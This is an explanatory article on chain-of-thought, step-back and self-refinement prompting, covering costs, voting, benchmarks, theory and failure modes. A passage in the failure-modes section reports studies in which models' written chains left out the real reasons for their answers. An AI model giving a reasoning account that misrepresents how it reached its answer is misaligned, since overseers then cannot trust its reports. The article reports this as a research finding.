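# Chain-of-thought, step-back and self-refinement prompting for language-model agents

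## What these prompting methods are and what they spend

Chain-of-thought, step-back and self-refinement prompting instruct a language model to do more work on a question before giving its final answer. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps. Step-back prompting asks it to state the general principle behind a problem, then use that principle to solve it. In self-refinement, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it. Researchers introduced all three methods in 2022 and 2023. None of them alters the model, so anyone who can write an instruction can use them, and developers have built them into a lot of software.

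The extra work costs computation, money and waiting time. How much it costs follows from the way a model produces text.

### Tokens, prompts and the cost of an answer

Given a text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are short words or fragments of longer ones. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same question should get the same answer every time. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling), repeated runs produce different text and sometimes reach different answers.

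A prompt is the text the model starts from. It contains the question, any instructions and often a few solved examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, call a prompt with examples "few-shot" and one without them "zero-shot". Each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written, so once the model writes an intermediate result, the next step can build on it.

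Each generated token takes another pass through the model, so a longer answer requires more computation. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a common approximation of 2 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens generated. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 0.7 trillion operations for a five-token answer and 28 trillion for a 200-token one. The formula leaves out processing the prompt, which matters for any method that feeds earlier drafts back in. Providers charge for both input and output tokens. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

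Test-time compute is the usual name for the computation a model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Raising accuracy by using more test-time compute is called test-time scaling.

### The three methods on one problem

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reproduces a school arithmetic problem that can serve as an example. Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell in total? The answer is 48 + 24 = 72. The table gives one possible wording of each method's prompts, with a plain request for the answer at the top.

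| Method | Instructions, in order | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Problem, then "Give only the final number." | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought | Problem, then "Let's think step by step." | 1 |
| Step-back abstraction | (1) Problem, then "What general principle does this problem rest on?" (2) Problem and principle, then "Use the principle to solve the problem." | 2 |
| Self-refinement | (1) Problem, then "Solve this." (2) Problem and draft, then "Find any mistakes, or reply CORRECT." (3) Problem, draft and criticism, then "Write a better answer." Repeat 2 and 3. | 2 or more |

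With the direct prompt, the model has to produce "72" immediately, in a token or two. "Let's think step by step", the phrase Kojima and colleagues made famous, elicits something like "In May she sold 48 / 2 = 24 clips, and 48 + 24 = 72", which takes perhaps thirty tokens. Kojima and colleagues then made a second call that fed the reasoning back with the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" so that a program could extract the number. Current models will usually put the answer in a requested format within a single call.

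Step-back abstraction would first produce a principle such as "a total is the sum of its parts, and half as many means dividing by two." A second call would then apply it to the problem. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for harder questions, and on a problem this easy the principle adds little besides extra tokens.

For self-refinement, suppose the draft stops too early and gives 24. The model then criticizes the draft, pointing out that 24 covers May alone, revises the answer to 72, and finds nothing wrong in a second round of criticism. That makes four calls. A correct draft that passes the first criticism needs only two. The developer sets the maximum number of rounds. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) allowed four, or up to nine calls, and *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) allowed five, or up to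 eleven. Later calls also have longer prompts, since Madaan and colleagues include every previous draft and criticism.

### Longer answers or more of them

A model can use more compute at test time in two basic ways. Sequential scaling lengthens one line of work with more reasoning steps or rounds of revision, each building on the last. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) classifies chain-of-thought and self-refinement as sequential. Step-back prompting is also sequential, since its second call depends on its first. Parallel scaling has the model answer the same question several times independently and then selects one answer.

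The simplest selection rule is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which returns the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought per question from Google's PaLM-540B. Majority voting raised accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, but the model had to generate about forty times as much text.

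Voting works when correct answers agree with each other more than wrong ones do. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60 percent of the time, independently on each run, the majority of three runs is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65 percent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 percent as more runs are added. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, a vote of three lowers accuracy to 35 percent. A lower accuracy can be enough when a question has many possible answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that is right on 30 percent of its runs, where the correct answer still wins the vote because the errors scatter over many different values. Voting needs at least three samples, because two that disagree have no majority.

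The alternative to a vote is a verifier, which is anything that checks or scores the candidates, such as a second model trained for the purpose, the same model acting as judge, or a real test. Yang and colleagues had GLM-5, a low-cost model, write two programs for each of 100 programming tasks and kept whichever passed more of the task's example cases. Correct submissions rose from 66 to 81, at about twice the cost. On mathematics, where no such test exists, they compared voting with judging on the same 292 sets of three answers. Voting chose a correct answer for 182 sets and the model judge for 186 (with a fallback to the first answer when the judge returned nothing usable), and voting was 12 to 21 percent cheaper.

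No selection rule can find a correct answer if all the candidates are wrong. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it takes about 690 samples to have an even chance of one correct answer, and that answer would lose any vote. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), this is why each further problem solved by sampling often takes exponentially more computation once the easy ones are solved.

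*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds search over unfinished answers, in which a program scores partial solutions and extends the promising ones. Many practical systems mix all of these methods.

### Where the idea of scaling it came from

The idea of trading training against thinking time is older than chatbots. Snell and colleagues trace one precursor to A. L. Jones, who studied the trade-off in 2021 for programs that play the board game Hex. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tried it on language models at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions per problem and had a trained verifier choose one, which raised accuracy about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. Past 400 samples accuracy began to fall, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier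 rates highly. They also found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6 percent of the problems when it wrote out the solution first, but only 5.2 percent when it was trained to give just the answer.

Snell and colleagues then compared sequential and parallel uses of computation. They tested PaLM 2-S*, another Google model, on 500 competition mathematics questions, sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. At each level they varied how they divided a fixed compute budget between successive revisions and independent samples. The model did best on easy questions with revisions alone and on harder ones with a mixture, but nothing helped much at the hardest level. Choosing the split by difficulty beat ordinary sampling with a verifier while using as little as a quarter of the computation (64 samples against 256), not counting the computation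 needed to estimate difficulty.

Their best-known comparison is between the small model, given extra test-time compute, and a model about 14 times larger that answers once, with total computation, including training, held equal. If the larger model has M times the parameters, the smaller one may multiply its test-time compute by M + 3(M − 1)/R, where R is the ratio of tokens generated in use to tokens seen in training. For M = 14, that factor is about 258 under light use (R = 0.16) but only about 16 under heavy use (R = 22). The small model tended to win on easy and medium questions or under light use, and the large one on hard questions or under heavy use.

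These results do not apply directly to prompting. Snell and colleagues trained their model to revise because they considered simply asking a model to correct itself largely ineffective on reasoning problems. Even the trained model changed about 38 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones when there was no method for choosing among its revisions.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long reasoning without being prompted to. Yang and colleagues tested whether a cheap model could replace an expensive one, comparing both accuracy and cost in dollars. On 60 competition mathematics problems, they raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 76.7 to 86.7 percent by having it write three answers and choose among them, at 17.6 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 percent with a single answer, at 10.3 cents per problem. On the programming tasks, DeepSeek scored 99 percent on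 its own, against 93 percent for Opus, at about half the cost.

### Prompts, fixed sequences and agents

A zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt can be a single call. Step-back abstraction follows a fixed sequence, in which a programmer decides in advance to ask the model for a principle first and then for the solution. Self-refinement is a loop in which the model works only on its own text unless someone adds external feedback, such as a test result.

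An agent runs a language model in a loop. The model calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, or scaffold, which is the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of the state. The literature uses the word "agent" loosely, and Hu and colleagues include even plain chain-of-thought prompting among their hand-designed "agents".

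The distinction affects how extra computation can help. A model can discard a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem and try again, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file cannot start over. Yang and colleagues therefore let their agents draft several plans but carry out only one. Agents also use more computation before any prompting method is added. A single ordinary attempt was allowed 393,216 tokens, three times the allowance for a mathematics problem. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, across ten leading models, longer runs stopped helping beyond a certain point and the models were poor at picking the good attempt out of several.

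### The tests that recur

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for grading. The last three benchmarks in the table require an agent, while the rest require only an answer.

| Benchmark | Task | Success means |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problem of two to eight steps | Right final number |
| MATH-500 | Competition problem, one of 500 from the larger MATH set | Right final answer |
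| MMLU | Multiple-choice question from a wide range of academic and professional subjects | Right option |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice question in biology, physics or chemistry | Right option |
| DROP | Question that requires counting, comparing or adding facts in a passage | Overlap with the reference answer |
| HotpotQA | Question that combines facts from more than one Wikipedia article | Match with the reference answer |
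| ARC | Puzzle: infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | Exactly the right grid |
| tau-bench | Simulated customer-service conversation, with tools and company rules | Right final state of the records |
| SWE-bench | Real issue from an open-source software project | The project's tests pass |
| Terminal-Bench | Job at the command line, such as compiling code or configuring a system | The task's test suite passes |

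GSM8K, the source of the Natalia problem, leaves strong models little room to improve. Madaan and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 92.9 percent in 2023, before any refinement. ARC here means the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The "ARC-challenge" in Wang and colleagues' results is an unrelated set of science questions. Terminal-Bench exists in several versions. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, and in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) GPT-5.5 with the standard scaffold solved 21 of a 36-task subset. Yang and colleagues drew 30 tasks from version 4.0, where Opus 5.5 scored 43 percent, so the two scores are not comparable.

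Someone deciding whether to use one of the three methods needs to learn from the scores how much the method improves the same model's results relative to the cost of the extra tokens, and whether that improvement holds in a different domain or with a different model.

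## Chain-of-thought: prompting for written steps

Chain-of-thought is the oldest of the three methods and the easiest to try, since one model call is usually enough. A developer can get the written steps by showing the model some worked examples to imitate, or by just asking for them.

### Writing the prompt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the version with examples. They began with an ordinary few-shot prompt, in which each example is a question followed by its answer, and inserted the working between the two. With a single example, such a prompt could read:

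> Problem: A library has 40 chairs. It throws out 12 and buys 3 packs of 5. How many chairs does it have now?
>
> Solution: Throwing out 12 leaves 40 − 12 = 28 chairs. The packs hold 3 × 5 = 15. That makes 28 + 15 = 43. The answer is 43.
>
> Problem: Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell in total?
>
> Solution:

The model continues the text from there. It tends to follow the example's pattern by working out May's sales, adding them to April's and finishing with "The answer is 72." The ordinary few-shot prompt used for comparison would include only the last sentence of the library solution.

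Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. The exact wording made a moderate difference in arithmetic. Three of the authors each wrote their own version of the steps, and LaMDA-137B, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, scored 14.3, 15.5 and 17.6 percent on GSM8K with them, against 6.5 percent without written steps. The wording mattered more on some other tasks. In one, LaMDA had to say whether a coin still showed heads after several people had either flipped it or left it alone, and it scored 99.6 percent with one author's examples and 71.4 percent with another's. For reversing a list of five items, two authors could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

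The zero-shot version needs no examples:

> Problem: Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell in total?
>
> Solution: Let's think step by step.

Here the phrase is the start of the solution, so the model has to carry on from it. With a current chat model, a developer would normally put it in the instructions. Kojima and colleagues compared sixteen such openings on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, using an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002. Some of the results:

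| Opening words of the solution | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No reasoning phrase | 17.7 |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |

Worked examples that suited the task did better than the phrase. With eight of them, the same model reached 93.0 percent on MultiArith and 48.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 78.7 and 40.7 percent for the phrase alone. Eight examples without written steps gave only 33.8 and 15.6 percent. When Kojima and colleagues took the worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy on MultiArith was 27.0 percent. A developer without suitable worked examples is better off using the phrase.

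### Extracting the answer and voting

A program that uses the result has to find the answer in the text. Few-shot prompts make this easy because every example ends with the same phrase. Wang and colleagues had their program look for "The answer is" and take the first number after it. Kojima and colleagues had no examples to set the wording, so they used the second call described earlier and changed its wording to fit the question, such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" for multiple choice. Their program then kept the first text that fitted the answer format, so it took 375 from "probably 375 and 376".

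Majority voting requires samples that differ and final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or options. Raising the temperature makes samples vary more because the model chooses less probable tokens more often. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 0.7 to 1.0 as typical. Wang and colleagues' main results use 40 samples, but they suggest starting with 5 or 10, which should capture most of the improvement with a fraction of the computation.

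One example shows the kind of error the vote can correct. Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? PaLM's most probable chain subtracted only the first 20 miles and gave 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

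Voting also improves results with the zero-shot phrase, raising PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0 to 69.2 percent. Voting helped a weaker model, the 20-billion-parameter UL2, much less, raising its accuracy from 4.1 to 7.3 percent.

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when more of the samples agreed, so a split vote is a reason to send the question to a stronger model or a person. The probability that the model assigns to its own text is a poor substitute for this agreement. Weighting each vote by that probability, adjusted for length, left PaLM's accuracy practically unchanged (74.1 percent against 74.4), because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong chains.

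### The founding experiments

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models, always taking the most probable token. Their GSM8K results for three of the families show how much depended on size:

| Model | Parameters | Examples without working (%) | Examples with working (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
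| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

With eight examples in its prompt, PaLM scored 56.9 percent, narrowly beating the previous best of 55 percent, which had required training GPT-3 on thousands of solutions and adding a trained verifier. The method spread so fast largely because a short prompt could match the results of that training.

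Chain-of-thought prompting made the small models perform worse. They wrote fluent chains that made no sense, repeated themselves, or never reached an answer the program could read. To find out which errors larger models fix, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The model had misunderstood the question in 20 of them and left out a step in 18. The largest PaLM got many of these right. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion parameters, although their own figures show that the prompting had already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion.

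That threshold applied to the models of 2022. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters and found that each lost at least 52 points on MATH-500 without its chain of thought. The small models had learned to reason from the output of a much larger one, so a small model can benefit from written steps if it has been trained to use them.

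The benefit of written steps depended on the difficulty of the problem as well as the size of the model. On arithmetic problems with a single operation, PaLM-540B scored 94.1 percent with or without steps, and the largest GPT-3 fell from 90.9 to 88.8 percent with them. On the multi-step problems in MultiArith, steps raised PaLM-540B's score from 42.2 to 94.7 percent. Steps also helped models handle problems longer than any in the prompt. Given examples that joined the last letters of two-word names, PaLM-540B got 63 percent of four-word names right with steps but failed at the task without them.

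Kojima and colleagues measured similar gains from the phrase alone. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent with text-davinci-002 and from 12.5 to 43.0 percent with PaLM-540B. On CommonsenseQA, the phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8 to 64.6 percent, an early sign that the gain depends on the subject. These models all answered without showing steps unless prompted to. Newer models often write out steps unasked, so the prompt has less to add.

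### Why written steps can help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which send each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can combine information from all the earlier tokens at once, but the layers run one after another. A model with 80 layers can therefore perform about 80 dependent operations before it has to produce a token. A longer problem gives each layer more to process but does not increase this number.

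The model can get around this limit by writing intermediate results as tokens, because the next pass through the layers can start from what is already written. A model that writes two hundred tokens of working makes two hundred passes in sequence.

For example, a model might have to track five cards that start in the order A B C D E through three instructions: swap the first two cards, move the last card to the front, and swap the second and third. A model that writes down the order after each instruction produces B A C D E, then E B A C D, then E A B C D. Each line depends only on the previous line and one instruction, so the work per line stays the same however many instructions there are. A model that answers immediately has to find the combined effect of all the instructions within its fixed number of layers.

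In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what a transformer can compute as the number of written steps grows with the input length, n.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what a circuit of fixed depth can, even if its gates can count |
| About log n | Little more, if anything |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states, such as the card order |
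| About n² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a power of n |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the positive results by showing how to set a transformer's parameters so that each written token carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The negative results rely on the fact that one pass through a transformer amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. Computer scientists widely believe that such circuits cannot follow arbitrary sequences of state changes, but they had not proved this when the paper appeared.

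*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion for models that store numbers with a fixed number of bits. With T written steps, such a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. The researchers also trained models on tasks such as repeated squaring and combining permutations, as in the card puzzle. Chains of thought raised accuracy greatly, most of all in models with few layers.

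Merrill and Sabharwal had left open whether a short chain, with a number of steps proportional to log n, adds anything. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, show that it does not take a model beyond fixed-depth circuits. A chain that short has relatively few possible texts, so a circuit could check them all at once.

The theory is a limited guide to practice. A proof that suitable parameters exist does not show that training will find them, and the constructions assume an idealized transformer. The impossibility results concern inputs that grow without limit, whereas a real model with many layers can do a fair amount of computation in one pass. Even on the card puzzle, it could combine instructions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, covering 128 instructions in seven rounds. Some tasks that look sequential also have a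 shortcut. The coin puzzle only requires knowing whether the number of flips is odd or even, which a model can in principle find in one pass by counting the flips.

He and colleagues tested the account on a puzzle without such a shortcut. An object can have any of 60 orientations, and the model must name the final one after a series of rotations. Guessing is right 1.7 percent of the time. They trained small four-layer transformers to write down the orientation after every rotation, and these models solved puzzles of every length up to 128 rotations perfectly. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler text and made the model answer, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent. Models trained to answer without a chain could follow only about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

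Gai and colleagues ran a comparable test on arithmetic modulo 11, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. For ((7 + 8) × 3) − 5, the steps are 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves 4; then 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves 1; then 1 − 5 = −4, which is equivalent to 7. They trained three-layer transformers on expressions with 20 operations to write the first steps and then give the answer directly, and varied the number of written steps. Accuracy rose with the number of written steps and jumped sharply between 18 and 19, so leaving just two operations unwritten still lowered accuracy considerably.

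Large models show the same dependence, though less clearly. He and colleagues put the rotation puzzle in plain English to Qwen3-32B, an openly available reasoning model. With its full chain, the model was right 62 percent of the time after four rotations and 29 percent after eight. With filler in place of the chain, it was never right more than 3 percent of the time. The same substitution lowered the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition by 82 points. Some of that drop may have occurred because training gave these models little practice at answering from filler. The small transformers provide firmer evidence because the researchers could predict their score in advance.

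### Does the prompt only select a style?

A rival explanation is that the prompt steers the model towards text like the worked solutions in its training data. Textbooks, forums and homework sites contain many of these, and they are more likely to give a correct answer than a bare guess is. On this view, writing the steps does not itself help the model find the answer.

Several early results are consistent with this. "Let's think step by step" contains no information about how to solve a problem, yet it raised accuracy on MultiArith by 61 points, and the single word "First," raised it by nearly as much. The content of worked examples also matters surprisingly little. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in their examples' working with random ones, producing nonsense such as 7 + 6 = 5, LaMDA-137B still scored 14.9 percent on GSM8K, compared with 17.1 percent for the correct version.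 Kojima and colleagues found that everyday-knowledge examples improved accuracy on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, from 22.4 to 31.9 percent. They concluded that models mostly use the examples to pick up the format.

Wei and colleagues tested the two explanations by moving the working after the answer. The prompt still contained worked solutions in the same style, but the model could no longer use its own steps to reach the answer. LaMDA-137B scored 6.1 percent on GSM8K in this order, compared with 14.3 percent with the working first and 6.5 percent with no working. The order should matter much less if the style were responsible for the gain, so the result suggests that the model has to read its own intermediate results before answering.

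Their other two variants are less informative. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering and scored 6.4 percent. This rules out the idea that extra tokens help regardless of content, but we would expect the failure under both explanations, since a row of dots is not a worked solution either. In the other, the model wrote only an equation, which helped on simpler problems but gave 5.4 percent on GSM8K, evidently because turning the question into an equation took several steps itself. For a player who scores 4 points in the first half of a game and 25 percent more in the second, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and got a wrong answer. When it worked in sentences, it found 5 points for the second half and 9 in total.

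For at least one kind of task, the benefit of a chain of thought doesn't depend on the prompt selecting among styles the model learned in training. He and colleagues trained models from scratch on nothing but the rotation puzzle, so the models had no other styles to select from. They still reached perfect accuracy with the chain and did no better than guessing without it.

Both explanations probably hold, for different parts of the process. Worked solutions in the training data explain why a few words are enough to get the model to write steps, and serial computation explains why those steps improve the answer when each depends on the last. When a single pass is enough, as it may be for sorting messages into categories, the steps may use more tokens without improving the answer.

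### How the method goes wrong

Each step builds on the text before it, so an early mistake usually affects the answer. Wei and colleagues describe a problem about a woman who works 50 weeks a year, 35 hours a week as a teacher at $20 an hour and 15 hours a week as a coach at $30. LaMDA computed her annual coaching hours as 15 × 30 = 450, using the hourly wage instead of the number of weeks. It then used the 450 in the salary calculation, got that calculation wrong as well, and answered $36,500 instead of $57,500.

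Of 50 wrong GSM8K chains from LaMDA, 8 percent had only arithmetic errors, 16 percent had a number in the wrong place and 22 percent were missing one step. The other 54 percent contained more serious misunderstandings. A calculator that recomputes every equation therefore catches only some of the errors, and it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.9 to 58.6 percent. Slips like the wrong wage are easier to spot by sampling a few more chains and looking for disagreement.

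Another fault is having the model answer first and justify the answer afterwards, so that it can't use the written steps to reach the answer. Wei and colleagues tested a prompt with this order and found that the benefit of chain-of-thought disappeared. Developers can cause this by accident, for instance with an output template that puts the answer field above the reasoning field, but it is easy to spot in the output and fix.

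A chain that comes before the answer but has no influence on it is harder to detect. One test is to cut chains short and force the model to answer. If accuracy barely changes as the chain gets shorter, the chain probably has little influence on the answer. When He and colleagues kept the first 25, 50 and 75 percent of Qwen3-32B's chains on AIME 2024, accuracy was 13, 33 and 60 percent, close to the share of problems for which the kept part already contained the model's answer, so the answers clearly came from the written steps. He and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which chains often left out the real reasons for an answer, so a sensible-looking chain is weak evidence of how the model reached its conclusion.

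A model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. In one problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA worked out that each group had 12 penguins, then gave 12 as the number remaining without doing the subtraction. Wei and colleagues found flawed reasoning behind only one or two of 50 correct answers on GSM8K, but found it much more often on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which are easier to get right by chance.

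Kojima and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 sometimes reached the right number, then continued with unnecessary steps and ended on a wrong one. At other times it only rephrased the question. On multiple-choice questions it sometimes selected several options. When asked what a person needs to get in shape, it selected exercise along with two other options, and the program marked it wrong. Errors like these show up in the logs as missing or multiple answers. By counting them separately from wrong answers, a developer can tell whether to work on the extraction or the reasoning.

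The remaining drawbacks are cost and delay. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, a 200-token chain adds about 0.4 cents per question, and eight worked examples of 100 tokens each add another 0.3 cents in input on every call. Together they add about $7,000 over a million questions. The answer also takes longer to arrive because the model writes the chain first. With majority voting, the samples can run in parallel, so the wait is only as long as the slowest one.

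Asking for shorter chains saves money but can lower accuracy. With terse examples, LaMDA-137B's accuracy fell from 14.3 to 11.1 percent on GSM8K but rose from 36.7 to 38.7 percent on SVAMP, an easier set of word problems. This agrees with He and colleagues' theory that a developer can safely trim a chain until only the steps that depend on one another remain. A strict token limit can be worse than no chain, because the developer pays for reasoning that stops before it becomes useful. On the rotation puzzle, the Qwen3 models gained nothing from their chains until they had at least 512 tokens.

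## Step-back abstraction: asking for the principle first

Step-back prompting is meant to keep a chain of thought from starting with the wrong formula or fact. Zheng and colleagues call its two stages abstraction and reasoning.

For a science problem, the model usually writes down a law or formula in the abstraction stage. For a question about facts, it writes a broader question whose answer contains the one the user wants. If the user asks who employed Steve Jobs in 1990, the broader question is about Jobs's whole employment history. Decomposition, another prompting method, instead splits a question into smaller ones, such as whether Jobs had a job in 1990 and, if so, with whom. Many narrow questions lead to the same broad one, so a program that handles many questions about the same people could look up each person's history once and reuse it.

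### A physics problem and a question about a career

The prompts below follow the structure of Zheng and colleagues' but are shorter and use different worked examples. The first call asks only for the principle:

> Name the physics principles that the problem requires.
>
> Problem: A 3 kg cart accelerates at 2 m/s². What net force acts on it?
>
> Principles: Newton's second law, F = ma (force equals mass times acceleration).
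>
> Problem: The absolute temperature of an ideal gas doubles and its volume grows to eight times its original size. What happens to the pressure?
>
> Principles:

The model should continue with the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is absolute temperature. The program copies that text into the second prompt:

> Solve the problem step by step, using the principles.
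>
> (The cart problem and its principle, then "Answer: F = 3 × 2 = 6 newtons.")
>
> (The gas problem)
>
> Principles: Ideal gas law, PV = nRT.
>
> Answer:

On this problem PaLM-2L, a large Google model, replaced T with 2T and V with 8V to get P = nR(2T)/(8V), and correctly concluded that the pressure falls to a quarter. When it answered directly, it chose the option in which the pressure falls by a factor of 16, and only then quoted the ideal gas law. The model could already state the law but had skipped the substitution, so the instruction to work step by step may have helped as much as the principle did.

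For a question about a person's history, the first call asks for a broader question:

> Rewrite the question as a more general one that is easier to answer.
>
> Question: Which office did Winston Churchill hold in 1925?
>
> General question: Which offices did Winston Churchill hold during his career?
>
> Question: Which team did Carlos Ascues play for from 2013 to 2014?
>
> General question:

The model writes "Which teams did Carlos Ascues play for?" The program then searches a document collection twice, once with each question, and puts both passages into the final prompt:

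> Answer the question. Use the passages where they are relevant and ignore them where they are not.
>
> (Passage found with the original question)
>
> (Passage found with the general question)
>
> Question: Which team did Carlos Ascues play for from 2013 to 2014?
>
> Answer:

PaLM-2L answered "Benfica" when asked directly, but with the broader question it gave the correct answer, the Greek club Panetolikos. A passage that covers a whole career is easier to find than one that mentions a particular season, and the model then only has to find the right dates in it.

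### The original results in science

Zheng and colleagues tested PaLM-2L, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama2-70B on 151 high-school physics questions and 203 high-school chemistry questions from MMLU. Their step-back prompts contained one worked example. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

| Model and subject | Plain, no example | Plain, one example | Chain-of-thought, no example | Chain-of-thought, one example | Step-back |
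|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L, physics | 66.4 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 73.2 |
| PaLM-2L, chemistry | 70.9 | 75.6 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4, physics | 69.4 | 78.4 | 82.9 | 79.3 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4, chemistry | 80.9 | 80.5 | 85.3 | 82.8 | 85.6 |
| Llama2-70B, physics | 51.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama2-70B, chemistry | 55.7 | 58.5 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 66.7 |

The paper's headline gains for step-back prompting, 7 points in physics and 11 in chemistry, are measured against PaLM-2L's score with a plain prompt and no example. In chemistry, a single worked example without any principle accounts for almost 5 of the 11 points. Compared with the better of the two chain-of-thought prompts, step-back gained 8.2 points in physics and 5.2 in chemistry.

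GPT-4 gained much less over chain-of-thought, 1.6 points in physics and 0.3 in chemistry. The physics gain amounts to two or three of 151 questions. Llama2-70B did slightly worse in chemistry with step-back than with a worked chain of thought.

Step-back also did not improve results on GSM8K. PaLM-2L scored 84.3 percent with it, 84.4 percent with "Let's think step by step" and 84.5 percent with one plain solved example. The principles behind those problems are basic ones such as addition and subtraction, so there is little need to have the model name them.

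### How much of the gain came from retrieval

The largest gain was 27 points on TimeQA, a set of questions about who or what held a position at a given time. PaLM-2L's score rose from 41.5 to 68.7 percent, but the model was also given documents that a search had found for the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Zheng and colleagues also tested ordinary retrieval, which searches with the original question alone, so readers can see how much step-back added to retrieval. The other benchmarks in the table are SituatedQA, whose questions depend on a date or place, MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require background facts.

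| Benchmark | Plain (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Retrieval (%) | Step-back and retrieval (%) | Gain from retrieval (points) | Further gain with step-back (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeQA, all | 41.5 | 40.8 | 57.4 | 68.7 | 15.9 | 11.3 |
| TimeQA, easy half | 42.6 | 41.8 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 25.2 | 7.4 |
| TimeQA, hard half | 40.4 | 39.8 | 46.8 | 62.3 | 6.4 | 15.5 |
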